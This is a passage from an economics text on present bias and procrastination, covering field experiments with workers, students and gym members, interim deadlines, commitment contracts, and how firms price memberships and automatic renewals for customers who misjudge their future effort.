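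On randomly chosen days, workers could set a target. They earned the usual rate if they reached it, and half that rate on everything they had done that day if they fell short. Economists call this a dominated contract, because it never pays more than the ordinary one and sometimes pays less. Only a worker who knows about his present bias has a reason to choose it, because the penalty will keep him typing in the afternoon.

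When they had the option, workers chose a target 36% of the time, or 28% if absences count as refusals. About one worker in six never chose one. Workers would have missed the targets on about 9% of days under the ordinary contract, but with the penalty in place they missed them on only 2.6% of days.

Having the option raised output by 2% on average, which implies a rise of about 6% when workers took it. To put this in terms of pay, Kaur and colleagues later varied the piece rate at random. Raising the rate per field by a third increased output by 11%, so they would expect a 6% rise from an 18% higher piece rate. If β-δ preferences explain the result, 1/β is at least 1.18, so β is at most about 0.85. This is close to the 0.83 in the piece-rate example, where the principal had to raise the rate by 20%.

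The same figures show why a firm might not want to close the gap by raising the rate. Output in Mysore responded much less to pay than it does in the example, where a 20% higher rate produces 20% more work. If a firm raised the rate by 18% and got 6% more output, its spending on piece-rate pay would rise by 25%. It would probably lose money unless it could reduce the fixed part of the wage. Workers who chose a target produced the extra 6% at the old rate.

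The researchers also imposed targets on some days, and higher targets led to more output. The highest target raised output by about 6%, but workers' earnings didn't rise by a statistically significant amount, because they missed the imposed targets on 9% to 14% of days. Workers seem to have set their own targets more sensibly, since the option to choose one the evening before raised their earnings by about 3%.

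Workers chose targets about as often the evening before work as on the morning itself, which doesn't fit present bias. A present-biased worker should be more eager to bind himself in the evening, when the work is further away. Kaur and colleagues suggest that workers hesitated in the evening because they didn't yet know how slow the computer network would be or whether they would miss the bus. Consistent with this, workers with reliable computers were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose a target in the evening than in the morning, while those with unreliable ones were slightly less likely to. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the data.

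### The approach of payday

Kaur and colleagues paid everyone weekly but randomly assigned workers to a Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday payday, which let them separate the effect of payday from that of the weekend. Attendance and output both rose from the beginning of a worker's pay week to the end. Output rose by 8%, about as much as a 24% higher piece rate would have raised it.

Ordinary impatience can't plausibly explain this, because an exponential discounter would have to discount pay by 4% a day, or well over a million per cent a year. The β-δ model doesn't fit well either. It implies that output should stay flat until payday and then jump, but output rose fairly steadily and dipped slightly on payday, when workers had to stop at least 20 minutes early to collect their money. Kaur and colleagues think a hyperbolic model, in which impatience fades gradually as pay gets further away, fits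 better.

The effect is also surprising because people in the laboratory experiments showed little present bias about money. But the Mysore workers were earning their living rather than a fee for taking part, and some may have spent their wages as soon as they got them, which would make pay more like an immediate reward. The workers' choices between cash payments didn't predict who would respond most to payday.

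Workers whose output rose more than average on paydays were 14 percentage points more likely to choose a target, and having the option raised their output by about 9% more than it did for the others. Many workers in both groups tried targets in the first weeks, but after two months the gap had widened to 21 percentage points. Curiosity or confusion is therefore unlikely to explain the demand, since either should have faded in both groups. The payday effect did not shrink with experience, so workers apparently learned to manage their procrastination rather than getting over it.

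In *Self-Control and the Development of Work Arrangements* (2010), Kaur and colleagues argue that one way a firm can help its workers is to shorten the wait for a reward. A self-employed dressmaker earns nothing until a dress sells, but an employer can pay her regularly in the meantime. Frequent pay has drawbacks, however. Some of the Mysore workers asked the managers to hold back their wages for weeks so they could save for something large. The experiment's nine managers, who had fixed salaries, chose monthly pay over weekly. Paying a present-biased person sooner may get more work out of him but also make it easier for him to spend the money.

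Sharper incentives can also hurt workers who don't need them. Kaur and colleagues describe a labour market in which firms can't tell which workers are present-biased. Firms that offer steep penalties or close monitoring get more work from biased employees, and in equilibrium unbiased employees may have to accept the same conditions. An unbiased worker then risks losing half a day's pay if the network fails, even though he didn't want help with self-control.

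### Rewards on the spot

The gap between effort and reward is even longer at school than at work, since most of the benefit of studying comes years later. Levitt, List and colleagues (2016), in *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, offered pupils rewards for doing well on tests that otherwise mattered little to them. One reward was $20 for improving on the previous test, according to a 2012 summary by the NBER, an American economic research organisation. Scores rose substantially when pupils received the reward immediately.

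In an earlier version of the study, Levitt and colleagues reported that the rewards had no effect when they were delayed. They consider this consistent with hyperbolic discounting, but the usual estimates of present bias would predict a much smaller drop. With β = 0.83, a delayed $20 should motivate a pupil about as much as an immediate $16.60, so most of the effect should have remained. Pupils may also have doubted that the money would come, or found a distant reward too vague to think about during a test. A school that could only pay later might therefore do better to make the promise more believable than to make the prize larger.

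Non-financial rewards could be much cheaper than cash for the same improvement among younger pupils, but they worked less well with older ones. In the earlier version of their paper, Levitt and colleagues found no extra effect from presenting the reward as something the pupil could lose, and in the published article they found only suggestive evidence of one.

The researchers infer that pupils may invest too little in their education because its rewards nearly always come late. The experiment supports this only indirectly, since it measured effort on tests rather than months of study. A pupil can try harder on a test as soon as somebody offers him $20, but to learn more he has to start work long before the test, so even a reward paid on the day of the test would come long after much of the work.

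## Do deadlines, smaller steps and self-imposed penalties help?

A school that can't pay pupils for every evening's study can still set interim deadlines for parts of the work. These deadlines remove the option of doing the work later without adding to the reward, so they never benefit an agent without present bias, though they sometimes benefit a present-biased one.

### How a deadline raises total effort

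In *Performance of Procrastinators*, Herweg and Müller (2008) study an agent who has two periods to do two tasks. He can divide his time between them as he likes and gets the reward at the end.

Suppose a student has two problem sets and two days. After x hours on a set, another hour on it is worth 12 − x to him. After e hours of work in a day, the marginal cost of effort is e. Without present bias, he would work six hours a day and spend six hours on each set.

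Now suppose he is naive, with β = 0.8. If both sets are due on the second evening, he works 5.05 hours on the first day and plans to work 6.32 on the second, but then does only 5.41. If one set is due on the first evening, he works 5.33 hours on each day. The earlier deadline raises his total from 10.47 hours to 10.67.

The deadline makes today's hours more valuable, because the first set will get only the hours he gives it today. Without the deadline, he expects tomorrow's long session to improve both sets, so an extra hour today seems to add little. Herweg and Müller prove that the deadline raises total effort and makes the agent better off by his long-run preferences, whether he is naive or sophisticated. The gain in this example is modest. He works 2% more, and the deadline recovers about a quarter of what he loses through his bias.

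The timing of the offer also matters, because a sophisticated student would accept the deadline a week ahead but refuse it on the first morning, when it means more work that day. A teacher who lets students vote on deadlines should therefore hold the vote early.

### Deadlines that are too far away

*Interim Deadline for Procrastinators* (Razumovskii, 2023) looks at a single project that lasts many days. As in the earlier examples, effort e brings a later benefit of e and costs e²/2, so an unbiased agent does 1 unit a day and a present-biased agent does β. Under the deadline, the agent must reach a given total by a given day.

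The table shows what a naive agent with a strong bias (β = 0.5) does if he must reach the total that an unbiased agent would have reached by then.

| Deadline | Effort on each day | Surplus with the deadline | Surplus without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of day 2 | 0.67, 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| End of day 4 | 0.57, 0.69, 0.91, 1.83 | 1.51 | 1.50 |
| End of day 5 | 0.56, 0.63, 0.76, 1.02, 2.03 | 1.77 | 1.88 |

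A later deadline gets more total work out of a procrastinator, but it also gives him more days to postpone it. He ends up doing twice the sensible amount on the last day, and once the deadline is as late as day 5, the exhaustion outweighs the value of the extra work. A principal who cares only about output would still prefer the later deadline.

A naive agent sees no need to set himself a deadline, and a sophisticated one sets the best deadline. A partially naive agent sets one too late because he underestimates his bias. Razumovskii calculates that an agent who recognises less than about half of his bias makes himself worse off by setting his own deadline. Above that level, a self-imposed deadline helps people with a strong bias but can still hurt those with a mild one, because their best deadline is later and they overshoot it by more. Augenblick and Rabin's participants recognised at most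 24% of their bias, so the model implies that they should let someone else set their deadlines.

### Three experiments that disagree

The best-known evidence comes from Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). In their first study, professionals on a course at MIT had to write three short papers. Some had fixed, evenly spaced deadlines. Others chose their own, and 73% of them made at least one paper due early. In the second study, people proofread three texts and were paid according to the quality of their work, with a penalty for each day they were late. Those with evenly spaced deadlines found the most errors and reported spending the most time, followed by those who chose their own deadlines and then those with only a final deadline.

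Herweg and Müller's model predicts the proofreading result. The first study is harder to use as evidence because accounts of its results conflict. Herweg and Müller report that students with fixed deadlines got significantly better grades than those who chose their own. But Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, reanalysed the raw data and found no significant difference on the papers themselves. They found a significant difference only in the final course grades, which included other work, and they describe it as favouring the students who chose their own deadlines.

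*Field and online experiments on self-control* (Burger, Charness and Lynham, 2011) also studied students' work and found no benefit from deadlines. Razumovskii describes the effect it found as negative.

Bisin and Hyndman ran their own experiment with students at New York University, who had to put lists of 150 or 200 made-up words into alphabetical order. This usually took less than an hour. In one version, 81 students had a week to do one list for $20. In the other, 197 students had two weeks to do three lists for $15 each.

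| Deadlines | One list: share completed | Three lists: share completed |
|---|---|---|
| Only the final one | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| Evenly spaced | not tested | 40.6% |
| Chosen by the student | 57.1% | 36.8% |

The difference for one list could easily be due to chance. With three lists, students who could set their own deadlines completed significantly fewer than students who had only the final deadline. Many still wanted deadlines, and between a third and three-fifths of those who could set them, depending on the session, set an early deadline for the first list.

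Completions jumped just before each evenly spaced deadline, so the deadlines did prompt students to act. For the first two lists, students with these deadlines had at least as many completions by the deadline as students without them. But the students without them could keep working after those dates, and they had completed more by the end. Many students with deadlines started late and then made a mistake. The software told them only that the list contained an error, not where it was, and they often had no time left to try again. Students who gave up on one list rarely attempted the next.

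The penalty for lateness probably explains much of the disagreement. Ariely and Wertenbroch's participants lost a little for each day they were late, whereas Bisin and Hyndman's lost the whole $15. The tasks also differed. A proofreader who puts in another hour finds more errors, so a deadline that spreads the hours out improves the result. An alphabetical list is worth nothing until it is perfect, and the students had to finish it within two hours of opening it, so they couldn't spread the work over several days. They needed a free evening, and an early deadline gave them fewer to choose from. This suggests that interim deadlines suit long tasks that improve with more work, as long as the penalty for missing one isn't severe.

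### When nobody knows the deadline

Sometimes the agent doesn't know his deadline, because a client may withdraw an offer or a manager may ask for the draft on any day. In a paper on deadlines, Serena considers the value of knowing the date. For a single task, the answer in the β-δ model is simple.

Suppose finishing the task requires effort of 10 and brings a later benefit of 20, and waiting does no harm unless the opportunity disappears. With β = 0.8 and a known final date, the naive agent waits until the last day and then does the task, because the discounted benefit, 0.8 × 20 = 16, is greater than the effort of 10.

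Now suppose there is no fixed deadline, but each night the opportunity disappears with probability q. Doing the task today is worth 16 − 10 = 6 to him. Planning to do it tomorrow is worth 0.8 × (1 − q) × 10, or 8(1 − q). He therefore acts at once if q is at least 25%. If q is 10%, he puts the task off every day until the opportunity is gone. A sophisticated agent would wait at most two days, with at most a 19% chance of losing the opportunity.

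Whether a principal gains by hiding the deadline therefore depends on how the agent sees the risk. If the risk worries him enough, he does the work on the first day instead of the last. If it worries him slightly too little, a naive agent does nothing, though he would have met a fixed deadline.

### Choosing a route one step at a time

Larger jobs consist of several steps and can often be done in more than one way. Kleinberg and Oren represent such a job as a graph, in which points stand for stages of progress and arrows for steps, each with a cost. At every point, a naive agent compares all the routes to the goal, counting the cost of the next step in full and multiplying the costs of later steps by β. He takes the first step of the route with the lowest total and then compares again.

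One of their examples uses β = 0.5 and the costs below. To make it concrete, suppose the agent must analyse survey data, either by learning the proper software or by hand.

| Route | Cost of each step | True total | How it looks at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the software, analyse, write up | 16, 2, 2 | 20 | 18 |
| Enter data by hand, check it, write up | 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 16 |
| Enter data by hand, skip the check, untangle and write up | 8, 2, 16 | 26 | 17 |

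He starts entering data by hand and intends to check it. Once he has entered it, checking and writing up seems to take 8 + 4 = 12 units of effort, while skipping the check seems to take 2 + 8 = 10. So he skips it and spends 26 in all, the most of the three routes, on a route he never planned to take.

He may also give up partway. Suppose a job has two steps, which take 1 and 4 units of effort, and a reward worth 7. He counts anything that comes later at half its value, so at the start the job seems to take 1 + 2 = 3 units for a reward of 3.5, and he begins. When he reaches the second step, it takes the full 4 units and the reward still seems worth only 3.5, so he stops. Kaufmann's Alice also gave up partway, but this job, unlike hers, was worth doing, because it takes 5 units of effort in total for a reward of 7.

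The waste can be enormous if the job gets harder with delay. Suppose β is 0.8 and the effort needed to finish grows by 20% a day. Tomorrow's effort looks like 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of today's, so a naive agent waits each day, and after thirty days the job takes about 237 times as much effort. Kleinberg and Oren prove that any graph in which the waste grows exponentially with the graph's size must contain a large copy of this pattern, in which the agent could go straight to the goal at each stage but moves on to a later stage. Gravin and colleagues let the bias vary at random from step to step and find conditions under which the worst-case waste stays bounded. If the bias varied in this example, the agent would finish on the first day his β rose above about 0.83.

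### Removing and adding steps

A principal can sometimes help by removing a route. In another of Kleinberg and Oren's examples, a student must do two projects during a three-week course. A week costs her 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. The reward for passing is 16, and β is 0.5.

She does nothing in the first week and plans to do one project in each of the other two. In the second week, the perceived cost of that plan is 4 + 2 = 6, while the perceived cost of leaving both projects to the end is 1 + 4.5 = 5.5, so she waits. In the third week, she faces a cost of 9 for a reward that feels like 8, so she drops out. If the teacher requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one then and the other in the third week, and passes.

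Removing a route that nobody completes can also do harm. Suppose an employee with β = 0.5 is learning a new system for a reward of 20, which feels like 10 in advance. The introduction takes 4 units of effort. He can then take an intensive course for 10 and finish for 1, or muddle through for 4 and finish for 10. At the start, the intensive route feels like 4 + 5.5 = 9.5, which is less than 10, so he begins. After the introduction, the course feels like 10 + 0.5 = 10.5, which is too much, but muddling through feels like 4 + 5 = 9, so he does that and learns the system. If the firm cancels the course because nobody takes it, the remaining route feels like 4 + 7 = 11 at the start, and he never begins.

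Kleinberg and Oren found this surprising. They prove that a designer who removes everything unnecessary is left with at most one such unused option at each stage. The option works like the career that a naive worker never takes up, except that here the false hope leads him to something worthwhile.

Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, let the principal add steps as well as remove them. She wants to make as few changes as possible and still get the agent to complete certain critical steps. In their example, Alice leads a team in which Bob must deliver a piece of software. She wants him to test it fully. The reward is 36, and Bob's β is 0.5, so it feels like 18. He has three main options:

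| Route | Cost of each step | How it looks to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Full testing | 10, 10, 10 | 20 |
| Default settings, partial testing | 10, 8, 8 | 18 |
| Shortcut | 10, 2, 10 | 16 |

Bob would take the shortcut. If Alice only removes it, he takes the default route, so she also adds a link of cost 1 from the end of the first default step to the start of full testing. When Bob finishes that first step, completing the default route seems to him to cost 8 + 4 = 12, and switching seems to cost 1 + 5 + 5 = 11 if both testing steps lie in the future. He therefore switches and does the full testing.

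Bob's total cost is 31, compared with 22 for the shortcut, so these changes benefit Alice rather than him. They also depend on her knowing his bias accurately. If his β were just under 0.50, he would give up at the start, and if it were above about 0.58, he would stay on the default route. Even with full information, finding the smallest set of changes is computationally hard. Belova and colleagues prove that this holds even for graphs with a very simple, almost tree-like structure, though they give efficient methods for simple graphs in which the remaining costs take few different values.

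Dividing a task into smaller steps needs less precision. Suppose a task costs 12 and brings a reward of 16, and that people's values of β are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the task is a single step, only the quarter of people with β of at least 0.75 will do it. Kleinberg and Oren show that the best division into two steps is 4 and then 8, which half of them complete. Only 40% would complete two equal steps of 6, because the first step has to be small enough that people will take it with the rest of the work still ahead. With the best division into four steps, 71% would finish.

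Nobody wastes effort under the best division, since anyone willing to take the first step is also willing to take the rest. But in this calculation, people can only continue or quit. A naive agent who can also postpone each step might start promptly and then put off the second step for as long as he would have put off the whole task. The even spread of β also exaggerates the benefit. Someone with β = 0.83 would do this task even if it were not divided.

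### Why few people should want commitment contracts

An agent who knows about his bias can also sign a commitment contract, which penalises or restricts his future choices for no financial gain. The Mysore workers' targets were contracts of this kind. Economists have often taken demand for such contracts as proof that people are aware of their bias.

Laibson argued in 2015 that the theory predicts little demand for commitment, because a person who is uncertain about the future also values flexibility. Suppose a gym visit has later benefits worth $8, and its cost in hassle and discomfort is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10 each day. A sophisticated agent with β = 0.8 goes when the cost is below $6.40, though he would like to go whenever it is below $8. His average gain is $3.07 a day.

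A penalty of $2 for staying at home would make him go on exactly the right days. But he would still stay at home one day in five and pay the $2, and his average gain would fall to $2.80. A penalty of $4.50 would make him go every day, including days when he shouldn't, and his average gain would be $3.00. He is better off with no contract, even though he knows his bias perfectly.

In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) prove that this holds for a wide range of costs. They also show that when costs are uncertain enough, people who think they are more biased should like these contracts less, because they expect to pay the penalty more often. With a β of 0.7, the $2 penalty would cost the agent an average of 36 cents a day instead of 27.

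### Choosing a penalty that is too small

A partly naive agent may also choose a penalty that is too small to make him act. Suppose a task costs 10 now and brings 11 later, and the agent's β is 0.8 but he believes it is 0.9. He expects to value the benefit at 9.9 when the time comes, so he thinks a penalty of 0.12 will be enough and signs a contract with that penalty. He actually needs a penalty of 1.5, so he fails to do the task and pays the 0.12.

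*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) reports a similar result among 913 people on low incomes in the Philippines. Half of them, chosen at random, could open an account that committed them to regular deposits, with a penalty for default that they chose themselves. About 27% of this half opened one. By the date of their savings goal, the half offered the account had saved an average of 429 pesos (about $10) more than a control group, which had saved 27 pesos.

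Of the people who opened the account, 55% defaulted and paid a penalty of between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the first deposit, so most of these people had saved little by then. Most clients either stopped at once or completed the whole plan. John finds this hard to explain by bad luck, which would have caused defaults at all stages.

People who seemed more aware of their bias were less likely to open the account. Those who did open it chose larger penalties and defaulted less. This fits the theory, though John had to infer awareness from survey questions. Saving also differs from effort, because people who can't spare the money may default however determined they are. But John's review of other commitment contracts, for purposes such as exercise and giving up smoking, also found that often fewer than half of the people who signed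 followed through. The Mysore workers were an exception, and John notes that they chose cautious targets and faced a large penalty.

### Committing to more and to less

Many people sign commitment contracts, although theory predicts little demand for them. To investigate why, Carrera and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 8, 12 or 16 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer could never pay more than the certain one, but 64% took it for 8 visits, 49% for 12 and 32% for 16.

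The researchers also offered people $80 on condition that they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times, and between 27% and 34% accepted. Nearly half of those who committed to going more often than some threshold also committed to going less often than the same threshold, which a wish for self-control can't explain. People who took one kind of contract were also more likely to take the other.

Carrera and colleagues think that many people misjudge unfamiliar contracts or tend to say yes to offers. Carelessness explains little of the demand for "fewer" contracts, because excluding people who failed the attention and comprehension checks reduced it only from 31% to 30%. People didn't confuse the two kinds of contract either, since those who expected to go often also expected to succeed under a "more" contract and fail under a "fewer" one.

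The participants had some self-knowledge. They expected to make about 13 visits if they were paid $1 for each, yet they valued this offer at $18.30 on average, which suggests that they valued the motivation as well as the money. But those who showed more of this self-knowledge were hardly more likely to choose commitment.

To test the link directly, the researchers showed a random half of the participants their own attendance records. In later rounds, they also told this group that earlier participants had overestimated how often they would go. With this added information, people made more realistic forecasts and put a higher value on being motivated, but their demand for the "more" contracts fell. The theory predicts this result when costs are uncertain, whereas we would expect the opposite if people signed because they knew their weakness.

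Carrera and colleagues estimate β at 0.55 and the believed β̂ at 0.84, a much stronger bias than in most laboratory experiments with tedious work. Part of the gap between forecast and actual visits might reflect optimism about free time, as in Breig and colleagues' model. Carrera and colleagues reply that the information changed β̂ but barely changed the estimates of β and the benefits of exercise, which would be an odd coincidence if their explanation were wrong.

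These results weaken other evidence that relies on who signs up for commitment. Bisin and Hyndman, for example, identified present-biased students by how likely they were to set themselves deadlines. In Berkeley and Mysore, however, the people who chose commitment showed more bias in their work, and in Mysore this link grew stronger with practice. A choice that someone has made many times is probably better evidence of their bias than their response to a new offer.

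The gym contracts still changed behaviour. A random group of participants received the contract for 12 visits whether or not they had wanted it. It added about 3.5 visits for those who had wanted it and 4.0 for those who hadn't, so letting people choose didn't direct the contract to those who would respond most. Carrera and colleagues estimate that, judged by their long-run preferences, the people who chose the contracts lost between $8 and $19 each on average, largely because many missed the target and lost the $80. The researchers calculate that paying everyone a small amount per visit could raise attendance by as much and do considerably more good.

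## What contracts do firms offer people who misjudge their future effort?

Carrera and colleagues looked for payments that would help gym members exercise more. A gym instead wants to earn as much as it can from its members, and it can set its fees based on how they are likely to behave.

In 2004, Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier modeled the contract a firm would offer people who misjudge their future effort, for any product that takes effort now and brings benefits later. The firm offers the customer, who is the agent, a two-part tariff with a fixed fee L and a price p for each use. He first decides whether to sign. If he signs, he later pays L, learns the effort cost c of using the product that day, and decides whether to use it. If he does, he pays p and bears c immediately, the firm incurs a cost a, and he receives the benefit b later.

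When the customer signs, the effort c, the price p and the benefit b of a visit all lie in the future, so he wants to go whenever c is at most δb − p. On the day, the effort and the price are immediate but the benefit still comes later, so he goes only if c is at most βδb − p. When he signs, he predicts that he will go if c is at most β̂δb − p. A sophisticated customer (β̂ = β) therefore predicts his visits correctly, while a naive one (β̂ = 1) expects to make every visit he wants to make.

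### Selling visits below cost

Suppose a visit has a benefit of 10 and costs the firm 3, β is 0.8, δ is 1, and the effort cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A visit is worth making if the effort cost is at most 10 − 3 = 7, which happens on 70% of days. If the firm charges 3 a visit, a present-biased customer goes only when the effort cost is below 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5, or half the time. If it charges 1, he goes when the effort cost is below 7, which is the efficient 70% of days.

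A firm with no competitors gains by charging 1 per visit, although it loses 2 each time, because it can recover the loss through the fixed fee. The customer will pay as much for the membership as he expects it to be worth.

| Customer | Price per visit | Visits he expects | Visits he makes | Fixed fee | His gain or loss | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 3 | 70% | 70% | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |
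| Sophisticated | 1 | 70% | 70% | 3.85 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Naive | 1 | 90% | 70% | 4.05 | −0.20 | 2.65 |

The naive customer expects to go even when the effort cost is between 7 and 9, but on those days, a fifth of the total, he will stay at home. The missed visits would have been worth 1 each to him on average, so he overpays 0.2 in the fixed fee. A customer who recognises half of his bias, with β̂ = 0.9, still overpays 0.15.

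### The pricing formula

Write F(x) for the probability that the effort cost is no more than x, and f(x) for its density, which measures how common costs close to x are. The firm's best price is

p = a − (1 − β̂)δb × f(β̂δb − p)/f(βδb − p) − [F(β̂δb − p) − F(βδb − p)]/f(βδb − p)

The price starts from a, the firm's cost of a visit, and the formula subtracts two discounts.

The first discount helps the customer with self-control. He expects to undervalue the benefit by (1 − β̂)δb on the day of a visit, so he will pay a higher fixed fee in return for a lower price per visit that offsets the undervaluation. The ratio of densities compares how many visits he expects a small price cut to add with how many it will actually add. A fully naive customer does not expect to undervalue the benefit, so this discount is zero for him.

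The second discount arises because he overestimates how often he will go. If the firm cuts the price by a penny, he will pay an extra penny in the fixed fee for each visit he expects to make. The firm gives up the penny only on the visits he actually makes, and keeps the difference. It keeps cutting the price until the loss on the extra visits cancels out this gain. A sophisticated customer predicts his visits correctly, so he gets no second discount.

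In the example, the density is 0.1 everywhere. The sophisticated customer's price is 3 − 2 − 0, the naive customer's is 3 − 0 − 2, and the half-aware customer's is 3 − 1 − 1, so all three pay 1. The prices are the same because the naive customer overestimates his visits by 20 percentage points at any price, and always overpays by 0.2. The firm can't increase his mistake by changing the price, so it chooses the efficient price.

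With other patterns of effort cost, the firm charges naive and sophisticated customers different prices. Suppose bad days are more common, so that the density rises in proportion to the cost. A lower price then increases the naive customer's overestimate, and the firm charges him 0.73. He goes on 53% of days instead of the efficient 49%. If good days are more common and the density falls steadily to zero at a cost of 10, the firm charges him 1.56, and he goes on 87% of days instead of the efficient 91%. Sophisticated customers pay 1 in both cases.

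The model gives the opposite result for products with immediate benefits and later costs, such as consumer credit. Firms price these above cost. A naive customer underestimates how much he will borrow, so a high interest rate does little to deter him from signing up.

### Seventeen dollars a visit

Most real gyms charge members nothing per visit, which would be the best price in the example if a visit cost the firm 2 instead of 3. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier examined the contracts and attendance of 7,752 people who joined three New England gyms between 1997 and 2001. At two of the gyms, members could pay $70 to $85 a month, pay for a year in advance at the price of ten months, or buy a ten-visit pass for $100.

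The clearest evidence comes from 866 people who chose the monthly contract without a large subsidy from an employer. In their first six months, they paid an average of $75 a month and went 4.4 times a month, or $17.27 a visit. Four in five would have paid less for the same visits with ten-visit passes. Over their whole membership, people on monthly contracts could have saved about $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid.

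People seem to expect to go to the gym much more often than they do. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked gym users at a Californian mall how often they would go the next month, and the average answer was 9.5 times. Members in the New England data went 4.17 times a month. A flat fee would have been a good deal for someone who went 9.5 times. But the researchers interviewed only 48 people and didn't observe how often they went. Carrera and colleagues provide better evidence of overestimation, because they could compare participants' forecasts with the same participants' attendance.

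### Why gyms renew memberships automatically

The annual contract ended after a year unless the member signed up again, but the monthly one continued until he cancelled it, in person or by letter. Cancelling is a small task that requires immediate effort, so the rule for when a naive agent stops delaying applies to it.

A fee of $70 a month is $2.33 a day. Suppose a member no longer goes to the gym and would pay $10 to avoid the effort of cancelling. If he is naive and β = 0.8, he cancels only if delay costs him at least $2.50 a day, so he never cancels. A sophisticated member would cancel within a day.

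As with other delayed tasks, slight naivety is enough to keep a member from ever cancelling. If he believes that his future β is 0.82 when it is 0.80, he always expects to cancel tomorrow and never does. In the two-part tariff, the same mistake would make him overpay by only 0.04. A firm therefore gains a lot from automatic renewal even if its customers are nearly sophisticated. It would gain nothing from automatic renewal if they were fully sophisticated, because they would foresee the trouble of cancelling and pay less to join.

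In the New England data, monthly members waited an average of 2.3 full months between their last visit and the end of their contract, and paid $187 in fees for that time. For a fifth of members, the gap was at least four months. After 14 months, people who had started on the monthly contract were 17% more likely to be members than those who had started on the annual one. The monthly starters had paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time and had attended less in the early months, so we would expect more of them to have left.

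DellaVigna and Malmendier calculated how long members would take to cancel if the effort varied a little around $15 from day to day. A sophisticated member with β = 0.8 would take about five days. A naive one with β = 0.7 would take more than 60 days, as the real members did, and the chance of taking over four months would also roughly match the data. The match depends on the effort being similar every day. If it varied a lot, even a naive member would soon have an easy day and cancel.

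### Other reasons to choose a flat fee

A high average price per visit doesn't by itself show that members are naive. The sophisticated customer in the example pays 3.85 plus a total of 0.70 for 0.7 visits, or 6.50 a visit, though a visit costs the firm only 3. He pays this willingly because the low charge for each visit gets him to go. Members' long delay in cancelling is the evidence against this explanation, since a sophisticated person would have avoided it.

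Some people may also dislike paying each time. DellaVigna and Malmendier asked the people at the mall to imagine expecting to go five times a month, which makes a $70 membership cost $14 a visit. Of the 48, 18 still preferred it to the $10 pass. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that forecasting errors may not account for all the flat fees. The trouble of buying a pass can't explain much, since buying one took only a few minutes and could save some members hundreds of dollars.

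Members probably didn't overpay mainly because they were unaware of the alternatives, either. Members of one health insurance plan could choose between 20% off a membership and paying $6 a visit, and the insurer told them about both options. Those who chose a monthly membership still paid $10.31 a visit. Forgetfulness could explain late cancellation but not the overpayment before it. Sales pressure could explain both, though it wouldn't make people at a mall overestimate their attendance. DellaVigna and Malmendier also found that the members who paid most per visit tended to take longest to cancel. The correlation was only about 0.19, but it suggests that overpaying and cancelling late have a common cause.

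They conclude that members are overconfident either about their self-control or about how efficiently they will get things done. The second explanation doesn't require present bias. A member might underestimate how busy or tired he will be, as the optimists in Breig and colleagues' experiment did, and make the same mistake about cancelling.

The difference affects whether the contract is efficient. Suppose a customer has no present bias but believes that every visit will take 1 unit less effort than it really will, with everything else as in the two-part tariff example. The firm's best contract charges him 2 a visit and a fixed fee of 4.05, the same fee the naive customer pays. Like the naive customer, he expects to go on 90% of days. But he actually goes on 80%, more than the efficient 70%, because he has no self-control problem for the low price to correct. He also overpays by 0.85, compared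 with the naive customer's 0.20, because he is wrong about the effort of every visit and not only about the visits he will miss.

### What competition changes

If several gyms compete for the naive customer in the two-part tariff example, the price per visit stays at 1, but the fixed fee falls from 4.05 to 1.40, which just covers the firm's losses on his visits. He then gets the whole surplus of 2.45, as much as a customer with no bias would. He still expects 0.2 more than he gets, but no firm profits from his mistake. When bad days are more common, the price per visit is inefficient and competition does not correct it, though the loss in that example is only about half a per cent of the surplus.

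Andre, Heidhues and colleagues (2026), in *Procrastination and Competition Failure*, argue that competition often fails to return the profits from late cancellation to customers, even though firms that expect to collect fees for years can offer a generous deal to anyone who joins. A customer who expects to switch provider soon gives little thought to the price he will pay after that, so firms have little reason to lower it.

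For example, suppose one internet provider charges $60 a month and another charges $50, but the more expensive one can connect a customer a week sooner, which is worth $15 to him. If he plans to switch to the cheaper one after a month, he expects to come out $5 ahead by starting with the more expensive one. If he then puts off switching for three years, he pays $360 more for a $15 benefit.

Free introductory periods don't solve the problem in Andre and colleagues' model. A customer who expects to leave when the free period ends ignores the price after it. He also undervalues a longer free period, because he sees it partly as a way to put off the bother of switching. Firms therefore offer a free period that may be very short, followed by the highest price at which he will still fail to leave. When customers can switch once a year, Andre and colleagues calculate that present bias makes the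 average markup about 90 times as high as with time-consistent customers. That figure depends on the model and on an estimate of present bias from other research, so it shows how strong the mechanism can be but doesn't measure how much people overpay.

Their survey supports the model's assumption about behaviour. In May 2025, they asked 3,449 Americans which internet, phone and streaming contracts they planned to leave within two months. A follow-up in July found that people had carried out only 39% of these plans. Most people also said they would turn down a cheap service that would switch provider for them immediately and without effort, which makes sense only if they expected to switch themselves.

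Making it easier to switch can therefore backfire. Customers may become more confident that they will leave soon, and so care even less about the long-term price when they sign up. Andre and colleagues suggest that strengthening competition at the start, or requiring customers to actively choose whether to stay, may work better.

### Contracts that last for years

Loans and savings plans can run for decades, which gives firms many chances to profit from customers' naivety. Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) show in *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* how a firm can do this by offering an option the customer never uses.

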